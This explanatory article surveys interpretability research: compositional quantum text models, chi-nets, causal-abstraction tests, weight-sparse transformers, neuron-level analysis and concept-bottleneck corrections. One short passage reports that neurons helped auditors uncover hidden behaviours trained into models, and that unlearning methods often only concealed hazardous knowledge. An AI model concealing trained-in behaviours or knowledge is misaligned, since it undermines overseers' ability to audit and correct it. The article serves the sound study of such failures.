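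The model answers a question by comparing circuits, using a method from a companion paper, *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024). It makes one circuit for the statement that Bob goes in the same direction as Alice and another for the statement that he doesn't. It then runs each statement's circuit in reverse after the story's circuit and discards John's wire. The better the statement fits the story, the more likely the qubits are to return to their starting state. The model chooses the statement with the higher probability.

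Duneau and colleagues made an easy dataset, in which people walk only north or south, and a harder one, in which they walk in all four compass directions. The training stories had at most eight people. In simulated tests on stories with up to 20 people, the two-direction model answered every question correctly. The four-direction model stayed above 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

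The researchers also ran 369 two-direction stories with 9 to 30 people on Quantinuum's H1-1, a quantum computer that stores qubits in trapped charged atoms. Accuracy did not fall significantly as the number of people grew. They had done all the training on an ordinary computer, which could also simulate the stories with up to 20 people, so the models' readability doesn't depend on quantum hardware.

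For comparison, Duneau and colleagues trained a small transformer and an older kind of language network, and tested GPT-4 in April 2024. All three scored close to 50 per cent on the stories with 9 to 20 people. The researchers say that no fair direct comparison is possible, and the DisCoCirc models had a lot of help. Those models treated every name as the same word, "person", while the two trained networks had to learn 30 names from a few hundred stories. The researchers also wrote some meanings in by hand, such as defining "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then "turns around". The GPT-4 result is little evidence of how current language models would perform.

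### What the boxes had learned

In the two-direction model, the points for north and south were almost opposite each other on the sphere, and "turns around" was about 6 degrees off a half turn. As a result, turning around 30 times had roughly the same effect as turning around once, when it should have had no effect. The "follows" box usually removed this error by moving both people's states close to north or south again. The model should therefore fail on a story in which someone turns around more than about 15 times in a row, even though it had a perfect test score.

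Inspecting the four-direction model revealed a more serious fault. The model placed north close to west and south close to east, and its "follows" box treated each pair as a single direction. Telling four directions apart takes two bits of information, but hardware limits led Duneau and colleagues to give each person only one qubit. A model they built by hand with two qubits per person solves the task perfectly.

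The four-direction model still scored above 80 per cent because few stories in the dataset end with the two people at right angles to each other. The researchers discovered this unintended imbalance by inspecting the model.

The researchers then checked their diagnosis by adding one more action to the end of each story. As expected, accuracy fell when someone turned left or right, because many more stories now ended with people at right angles. It stayed about the same after "turns around". When one person in the question followed the other or went in the opposite direction, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, because that action alone determines the answer. The researchers changed the stories and did not correct any value inside the model, but the results show that they could use the parts to predict how the whole model would behave.

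### Quantum and neural versions

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) compares DisCoCirc diagrams that use qubits with versions in which each box is a small neural network and each wire carries a list of numbers. The stories extend task 6 of bAbI, a set of artificial reading tests. In a typical story, Clara goes to the bathroom, Bill goes to the kitchen and picks up a football, and Clara then returns to the office. The question is "Is Bill in the kitchen?"

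Duneau tested several kinds of generalisation. Productivity means handling longer stories than those in training. Substitutivity means giving the same answer when synonyms replace some words, such as "journeyed" for "went". Systematicity means understanding new combinations of familiar words, in this case people and places that did not appear together in training. Duneau scored each model with the formula

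score = training accuracy × (1 − 2 × drop in accuracy on the test stories).

If accuracy doesn't drop, the score equals the training accuracy. The score depends on consistency as well as ability. For example, suppose two models both get 75 per cent of the test stories right. The one with 95 per cent accuracy in training would score 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, while the one with 80 per cent would score 0.80 × 0.9, or 0.72.

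| Test | What is new in the test stories | Quantum versions | Neural versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | More sentences | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | Synonyms | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | New combinations of people and places | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |

On the first two tests, all the models got about 90 to 97 per cent of the training stories and 70 to 80 per cent of the test stories right. On the systematicity test, the more flexible neural version did no better than guessing. It had the same diagram as the quantum version, with one box per word, so separable parts alone don't ensure that a model can recombine what it has learned. The box for "moved to" can fit the people and places in the training stories without learning a rule that works for others.

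These results do not yet show that quantum boxes are better. The models were tiny, Duneau could not fully tune all the neural ones, and the table shows the best model selected for each test. When Duneau repeated the productivity test with different data splits, results varied more for one quantum training method than for the neural versions.

In a fourth test, of overgeneralisation, Duneau gave some of the training stories wrong answers. A model that learns the general rule should still answer those stories correctly, while one that memorises will repeat the errors. The quantum model mostly followed the rule when up to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The neural model showed no clear pattern. Its accuracy on new stories of the same kind fell about as much when all its training answers were right as when half of those answers were wrong.

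### Why one model gave wrong answers

Duneau then inspected the quantum model from the productivity test to find out why it did worse on longer stories. Duneau measured the overlap between short pieces of story that should or should not mean the same thing, because drawing each box's effect on a sphere is practical only for very small boxes. An overlap of 1 means the model treats two pieces as the same for the purposes of the question, and 0 means it treats them as completely different.

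If the question is whether Andrew is in the park, "Andrew moves to the kitchen. Andrew moves to the park" should be equivalent to "Andrew moves to the park". The overlap between the model's representations of the two texts was only about 0.5, so the model retained some information about the kitchen. Duneau doesn't find this surprising, because the model's quantum operations are reversible and can't simply erase information.

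The model also had trouble with other people. Whether Andrew or Clara reaches the park first shouldn't matter once both are there, but the overlap between the two orders was low. The model was better at telling places apart. It mostly ignored people picking things up, as it should, but people putting things down affected its answers, perhaps because the data had few such cases.

Duneau concludes that the model had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" This explains why the model had trouble with longer stories, in which other people are more likely to visit the park. It also roughly predicts which stories the model got wrong. The model tended to answer wrongly when someone else was in the place in question, usually by saying "yes".

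The label "Is Andrew in the park?" was therefore misleading, even though the diagram connected the question to the correct wires. The separate boxes made the error easier to find, but Duneau also had to know which parts of a story should be equivalent. This is easy to judge in stories about people moving between rooms, but much harder in a medical report. Finding the error didn't provide a quick way to correct it, because it came from how several boxes worked together. For future models, Duneau suggests, among other things, adding extra qubits that the boxes can discard, which would let a model forget information.

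### From toy stories to ordinary text

The stories in the bAbI experiment use eight people, eight places, four objects and about 20 other words. Duneau drew the diagrams by hand, using the output of parsing software as a guide. For the walking stories, the researchers wrote a parser for the task and treated each phrase such as "walks north" as a single box.

Duneau also chose a part of English in which the meaning of a sentence depends only on its words and how they combine, which excludes idioms and words whose meaning depends on context. Sentences about beliefs are difficult too. "Is green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometer range" may describe the same things, but Mary can believe that grass is green without knowing about wavelengths. A model that builds the meaning of "Mary believes that grass is green" only from the meanings of its parts would have to treat the two beliefs as the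 same. Duneau argues that legal documents and logic puzzles may suit these models better, but the experiments didn't include any.

Other researchers have addressed some of these limits. In *Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts* (2025), Krawchuk and colleagues extended lambeq, the parsing software that Duneau used, from single sentences to whole texts. They say that no earlier method could cover a wide range of real-world text. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes DisCoCirc circuits for Urdu as well as English. Generating a circuit for a long text removes an important obstacle, but it doesn't show that the boxes have learned what their words mean.

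*Mu-DisCoCat* (Abbaszadeh, 2026) applies DisCoCat, a predecessor of DisCoCirc, to captioned pictures. The model first learns to represent individual objects from pictures that show only one, then keeps these representations fixed while it learns the relations between objects. This should prevent the parts for objects from encoding relations, much as pretraining "find" and "filter" helped in neural module networks.

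Duneau and colleagues estimate that simulating their quantum circuits exactly on an ordinary computer takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the length of the text. Large texts would therefore need a quantum computer, even if the boxes were easy to read. The neural versions avoid this exponential growth, but they are the ones that did badly on systematicity.

### A deeper network that researchers can analyse from its weights

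In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) introduced the χ-net, or "chi-net", a deep network designed to have weights that are easier to analyse. They looked for meaningful parts after training rather than naming them in advance. Their results are preliminary.

An ordinary layer computes weighted sums and then applies an activation function, which might, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. Such functions make it hard to work out from the weights how several layers act together. A χ-net layer instead computes two sets of weighted sums from the same input and multiplies them:

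new values = (A × old values) · (B × old values).

A and B are tables of weights, and the dot means the layer multiplies the two lists number by number. Each layer can therefore capture how pairs of values interact. A constant input of 1 also lets a value pass through without interacting with another. The whole network is a polynomial, which is a sum of products of its inputs. A three-layer network can multiply up to eight input values together. Researchers can analyse this polynomial with linear algebra, without running any examples.

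Dooms and colleagues use these tools to rank the directions in each layer by how much they contribute to the whole network. They tested the method on photographs of house numbers converted to greyscale. A three-layer χ-net identified about 85 per cent of the digits correctly, and they could remove about 70 per cent of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. Analysing each layer separately missed this simple structure. At one point between layers, the layer-by-layer analysis gave an estimate of the equivalent of 229 dimensions in use, while the analysis of the whole network gave about 6.

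About 90 per cent of the content of the first two multiplying layers, measured by the size of the weights, involved the constant input, so these layers mostly added patterns instead of multiplying them. The researchers could therefore trace the features for each digit back through the network and draw them as images. Many were recognisable as digits or pen strokes. In one case, a 3 looked almost like a 9, and the strongest feature favoured 9. But many smaller features counted against 9, so the network gave 3 a slightly higher score.

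The paper's abstract says that χ-nets are as accurate as ordinary networks, but its own table shows that they were slightly less accurate at every depth:

| Number of layers | χ-net | Ordinary network | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The gap of 1.5 to 2.2 points is small next to the 23 per cent that a purely linear model achieved, so the multiplications are clearly useful. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper χ-nets to have more complex interactions between layers, so larger ones may be harder to read. The features were also easy to recognise because they were pictures of digits, and features of a loan file or a paragraph would not have such an obvious visual form.

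## Tests for causal structure in ordinary trained networks

Most neural networks in use have no modules, word boxes or named concepts. If researchers could find readable causal structure in such a network after training, they would have less reason to accept the extra labelling or lower accuracy that special architectures can bring. Tull and colleagues thought researchers were unlikely to find it. Researchers can test for this structure because they can change any value inside a network and see how the output changes.

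### Copying a value from one run into another

The main test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which compares a network with a much simpler causal model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts both the network's answers on ordinary inputs and what happens when someone changes the matching parts of the network.

A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, and that a particular hidden unit holds the subtotal a + b. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 3, 5), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). The network outputs 9 and 15, and the subtotals should be 4 and 9. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, running the base input again but replacing the hidden unit's value with its value from the source run. If the hypothesis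 is right, the network now computes 9 + 5 and outputs 14 instead of 9.

A single pair of inputs can rule out some rival hypotheses but can't distinguish between all of them. The table shows the output that each hypothesis predicts for the tutorial's source input and for another source input.

| What the unit holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 14 | 20 |
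| a only | 12 | 18 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 21 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 | 9 |

Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score poorly, which means it solves the task by some other method.

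Developers can also use these interventions in training. For example, they can copy the value for 4 + 5 into the chosen unit and train the network to answer 14. This pushes an ordinary network towards a particular causal structure, but developers have to know in advance which structure they want, as they do with a concept bottleneck.

### Variables that no single unit holds

In a large network, the number of possible matches between variables and parts is astronomical. The subtotal may also be mixed with other information. Suppose two units hold these values:

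unit 1 = 2(a + b) + c

unit 2 = (a + b) − 2c

The network computes its answer as (3 × unit 1 − unit 2) / 5. For the base input, the units hold 13 and −6, and the answer is 9. Copying only unit 1's value from the first source input, 24, gives 15.6, which fits none of the hypotheses in the table. But (2 × unit 1 + unit 2) / 5 always equals the subtotal. If the researcher copies that combination instead and leaves the part that represents c unchanged, the network outputs 14.

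Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It learns an alignment map, which converts a layer's values into new variables and back. The search adjusts the map until copying one of the new variables changes the network's output as the simple model predicts. The original method allows only linear maps that in effect rotate the axes, as in this example.

### A matching that fits almost any algorithm

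The search favors maps that make the simple model's predictions come true, so a flexible enough map could succeed by performing the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, essentially any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each input produces a different internal state and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it.

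The internal state then uniquely identifies the input. An unlimited map can recover both inputs from their states, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm therefore passes the test even if the network never used it.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads a text that mentions Juana and Kristi and breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The simple algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested models with 31 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a public family of language models. A flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to the two smallest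 trained models, which never learned the task.

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do use non-linear representations. If large models use linear representations, a test restricted to linear maps misses little. But researchers who assume linearity cannot use the same test to establish it. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

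Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs can also expose some false matches. A map that captures how the model picks the recipient should not depend on the people's names, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly.

### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can produce false matches too. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender, but a network may track both number and gender.

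Suppose a network has one internal value that is −3 when the subject is a man and 3 when it is a woman, and this value doesn't affect the verb. A second value determines the verb and is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. It is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman". A linear map can define a new variable that combines the two values equally. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both values by 3. The gender value goes from −3 to 0 and the number value from −1 to 2, so the network outputs "are". This result suggests that gender controls the verb, although it has no such effect in a normal run.

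The researchers call this a parasite feature because it links a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

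This matters for corrections because someone could use a parasite feature to change an answer and be wrong about what they had changed. They also need to know where to make the change. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and a simple model can agree under interventions even if that agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A high score is therefore most convincing when the map is simple, works on unfamiliar inputs and identifies a specific place in the network.

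### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Researchers can avoid relying on a learned map if the network itself is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They did not decide in advance what any part should mean.

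They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of internal parts and connections, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

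One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, which are individual neurons or channels, and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

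A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign that one list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. As they expected, the complete model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, so studying the sparse model had revealed a weakness that both kinds of model shared.

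These examples are favourable because the researchers chose tasks that looked simple. They interpreted three circuits in detail, and each took about a day of work. The parts are also less separate from the rest of the model than the small circuits suggest. Four central components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

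The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a readable model as capable as the most advanced ones.

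A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This supports the view that sparse training makes the whole model more readable, not just the circuits researchers select.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to change an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the internal values of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's value for quotation type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a neuron channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments intervened on readable variables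 in an ordinary network, but they were preliminary, and the researchers chose the two cases by hand.

### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Sparse training would be less necessary if the neurons of ordinary models were already readable, but for years many researchers thought they were not. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding and cited one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small models. Researchers therefore trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to convert neuron activity into a longer list of features that they hoped would be cleaner.

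*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a model was given a city and asked for the capital of its state, small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

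Cammarata made the strongest claim in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped establish the older view and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the subject. The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The unit of study is a neuron pole, either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

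Cammarata says the exact percentage should serve only as a rough guide, because it depends on what counts as one function and on how weak activity is treated. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Cammarata treats this as one function with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two. Another neuron detects the Titanic but also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

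*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more direct measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish, with 95 per cent accuracy, passages that activated a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, since almost any description that mentions Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activity word by word. When the neuron was switched off, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of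 the damage that such a repair could at most undo. The researchers also found that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if the error could rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person reading one neuron label a second would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token in the largest model. Narrow questions need far fewer neurons, as the work on verb agreement shows, but someone first has to find the relevant ones.

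A description of a neuron that works on common text may miss the neuron's role in a rare and dangerous case. That matters because one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows programme, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two inputs that otherwise look unrelated. An automated description based only on what activates the neuron does not mention John.

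Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the individual cases they sampled. This figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90 per cent, which is an estimate of the share of neuron poles that have one main function across many texts. The "John" neuron, for example, can respond to very different subjects and still make a single contribution each time.

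Together, these studies weaken the argument that ordinary networks are unreadable because their neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. They also count against Tull and colleagues' doubt that researchers could find meanings after training. But a list of readable neurons is not yet a simple causal model of how the network reaches an answer, because such a model would also have to predict what happens when several neurons change together.

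### From readable neurons to corrections

Changing a fact in a model usually means changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person may be able to see how the model recalls it. Correcting the fact is harder, because a neuron that makes "John" more likely has no obvious correct value, unlike a false bone spur in the knee model. Changing the neuron may also affect every other text in which the model uses it.

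In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models' behaviour with chosen neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

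Steering pushes a model towards a kind of output, whereas a correction has to replace a particular wrong step and leave the rest of the reasoning intact. A changed output can also be misleading. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous information, and found that most appeared to hide it instead. Readable neurons helped reveal this, but they do not yet give people a usable way to correct a model's reasoning. Some developers therefore still build named concepts into language models, each with a value that a person can change.

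## Simulated corrections of intermediate concepts

Researchers have mostly tested concept corrections in image classifiers, usually with a script that replaces the model's predicted concept values with the true ones. These simulated corrections involve no human effort or error, so they show what a user with perfect knowledge and unlimited patience could achieve.

### One correction step by step

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to decide whether a photograph shows a particular species of bird. The concept predictor g gives two concepts a value between 0 and 1, and f combines them:

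score = 3 × striped chest − 2 × plain sides − 1.

The model turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A shadow hides most of the bird's striped chest in the photograph, so g outputs 0.2 for striped chest and 0.1 for plain sides. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, the probability is 0.35, and the model outputs "no". When the script sets striped chest to 1, the score becomes 3 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.8 and the probability 0.86, so the output changes to "yes".

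Nothing else in the model changes. The value for plain sides stays at 0.1, and g will make the same mistake on the next photograph with a similar shadow. Correcting a concept to its true value can also make a right answer wrong. If the bird belonged to another species with a striped chest, "no" would have been right, and the same correction would have changed it to "yes", because f has no other concept to tell the two species apart.

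### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, which differ in what f receives while it learns:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept values, although it will receive g's predictions once the model is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors.
- In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising a combined error:

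total error = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

In joint training, λ sets the weight given to the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that can use its middle layer for anything. When λ is very large, joint training resembles sequential training.

The choice between sequential and independent training affects what a correction does. Suppose shadows are so common in the training photographs that g outputs only 0.2 for most striped chests. Sequential training trains f on g's outputs, so f can compensate by giving striped chest a weight of 15 instead of 3, since 15 × 0.2 = 3. If someone then corrects the value to 1 for a bird that has a striped chest and completely plain sides, the score becomes 15 − 2 − 1 = 12, a probability of almost 1, and the plain sides hardly affect the result. Independent training trains f on the true values, so the weight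 stays at 3 and the corrected score is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, a probability of 0.5.

In the bird models trained sequentially or jointly, f received g's raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit, so the script had no true value to copy. Koh and colleagues instead used a typical high or low score from the training data. Joint training with probabilities in place of raw scores made corrections work better, but it raised the species error rate before any correction from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

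### The first results, from 2020

Before any corrections, the models had these errors:

| Training | Typical error in knee severity (scale 0 to 3) | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on knee x-rays, where a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary network. On birds, it reduced performance by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

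Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When the script replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, as expected from how f had learned. But in a joint model with a very small λ, the concepts had drifted from their labels, and replacing them with the true values made the predictions slightly worse. Corrections also became less effective when the researchers replaced the small neural network f with a single layer of weighted sums, even though the model was about as accurate before the corrections. A developer therefore can't tell from the accuracy of the concepts and the answers how well corrections will work.

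The knee task is a favourable case because radiologists grade severity from these same concepts. The script's values were imperfect, since most came from a single radiologist, while the severity grade was a consensus. Koh and colleagues took the results as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said this would need studies with people. Filling in a form for a research dataset also differs from checking a model's suggestions during a busy shift.

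The bird results are harder to interpret. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The script therefore supplied the species' typical traits even when an individual bird looked different, and each correction revealed something about the correct species. In principle, eight well-chosen yes-or-no facts could identify one of 200 species, because eight answers can combine in 256 ways. The researchers corrected a concept only if that part of the bird was visible, and they acknowledged that the results were still optimistic.

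### How many corrections a model needs

The number of corrections matters much more when a person makes them than when a script does. On the same bird photographs, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, needed 13 corrections per image to raise a model's accuracy from about 68 to 90 per cent. Each correction set one of 28 groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. It took 13 even though the software picked the most uncertain concepts first (those with a probability closest to 0.5). At ten seconds each, 13 corrections would take more than two minutes per photograph, which may be longer than an experienced birdwatcher needs to name the species.

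Most of these "corrections" probably confirmed values that were already right. The sequential model of Koh and colleagues got 3.4 per cent of the concept values wrong, or about 4 of the 112 for each photograph. If the model used by Singhi and colleagues was similarly accurate, the script often only changed a value such as 0.8 to 1. A person would still have to check each of these concepts.

Human error could easily cancel the benefit. A person who re-entered all 112 values and got one in 20 wrong would make five or six errors, more than the model made. That error rate is plausible because the dataset's labels were noisy enough to need a majority vote.

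According to Singhi and colleagues, many corrections are needed because changing one concept leaves the others unchanged. A bird with white wings is more likely to have a white belly, but an ordinary bottleneck does not update the belly when a user corrects the wings. They added a small network that adjusts the remaining concepts after each correction and keeps the values the user has set. It learns from simulated corrections which concepts tend to occur together, and developers can add it to an already trained model.

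| Goal | Corrections without the added network | Corrections with it |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: 93.9% accuracy, the level reached when every concept is correct | about 24 | about 16 |
| Animals: 98% accuracy | 19 | 12 |
| Birds: a tenfold reduction in concept error | 23 | 11 |
| Animals: a tenfold reduction in concept error | more than 60 | about 16 |

These are large savings, but the bird results may overstate how well the method works. All birds of a species have the same labels in this dataset, so the added network could learn each species' full set of labels and fill in the rest after a few corrections. This would help less with a real bird that looks unusual for its species. On a third dataset, of celebrity faces, accuracy stayed below 38 per cent even after the script had corrected every concept. The model had only a few noisy concepts, and correcting them can't add information that they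 leave out.

Singhi and colleagues also note that corrections sometimes lower accuracy, because ordinary training does not optimize a model for accuracy after a correction. Some developers therefore simulate corrections during training. The added network also improved a model trained this way, but by less.

### A control with shuffled concept labels

Accuracy can rise after a correction because the model received the right concept, or merely because someone changed its values in a helpful direction. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeats its corrections with shuffled labels to separate these explanations. Its model builds on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The model converts the photograph and each class name into lists of concept strengths, then chooses the class whose list best matches the photograph's, counting only the five concepts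 that contribute most.

The script added a fixed boost to every concept labelled as present in the photograph, rather than setting a single concept to its true value. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. The boost corrected 41.08 per cent of the wrong answers (roughly 3,750) and made 2.67 per cent of the right ones wrong (roughly 1,090). On the bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76.46 to 83.16 per cent, but almost one in ten of the right answers became wrong. Stronger boosts did more damage.

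When the labels were shuffled, the script boosted the same number of concepts in each photograph, but the wrong ones. Accuracy fell to 81.08 per cent on ImageNet and to 53.54 per cent on birds. Shi and colleagues conclude that the benefit of boosting depends on how well the concepts' names match what they represent in the model.

The boost may also have raised accuracy because the labels revealed the class. The researchers produced the labels with an object detector, which searched each training image only for concepts that a language model had listed for the true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, a photograph of a barbershop could receive boosts only for barbershop concepts, whatever it showed. In a separate check on a nearly identical model, the researchers switched off every concept that the detector had not searched for. This raised accuracy from 81.91 to 86.46 per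 cent without using any information about what was visible in the photograph. The gain of 4.55 points is close to the 5.32 points from the boost.

Shuffling removes information about both the photograph and the class, so it can't show which kind of information helped. A stricter control would take the labels from a different photograph of the same class. If accuracy rose almost as much, the gain would come mainly from the script revealing the class. The labels also contained errors. People who checked a sample could see 90.7 per cent of the concepts the detector had marked as present.

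The same problem can arise when the bottleneck consists of sentences. In the system that Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, one model writes several captions for an image, software removes any class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. A user can correct the model by editing a caption. The researchers also compile a list of typical phrases for each class by measuring how far the score for that class drops when they delete a phrase:

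importance = max(0, score with the phrase − score without it).

Inserting a phrase from the true class's list into a misclassified image's explanation would be a poor test of corrections. Choosing the list requires the correct label, and the phrases are on the list because they raise that class's score. In a fair test, the phrase would come from someone who can see the image but doesn't know its class.

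### Linking the concepts in a causal graph

The network added by Singhi and colleagues updates concepts based on which ones occur together, and a user can't easily see why a value changed. Other researchers connect the concepts in a causal graph, whose arrows show which concepts affect others. Correcting one concept then affects only the concepts downstream of it.

In the bird example, suppose that adults of the species usually have striped chests and young birds usually don't. The model could include "adult" as an upstream concept with the rule

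striped chest = 0.2 + 0.7 × adult.

If the model wrongly gives "adult" the value 0, "striped chest" is 0.2 and the probability of the species is 0.35, as before. Correcting "adult" to 1 raises "striped chest" to 0.9, so the score becomes 2.7 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.82. The correction improves another concept as well as the answer. In an ordinary bottleneck, "striped chest" would have stayed at 0.2.

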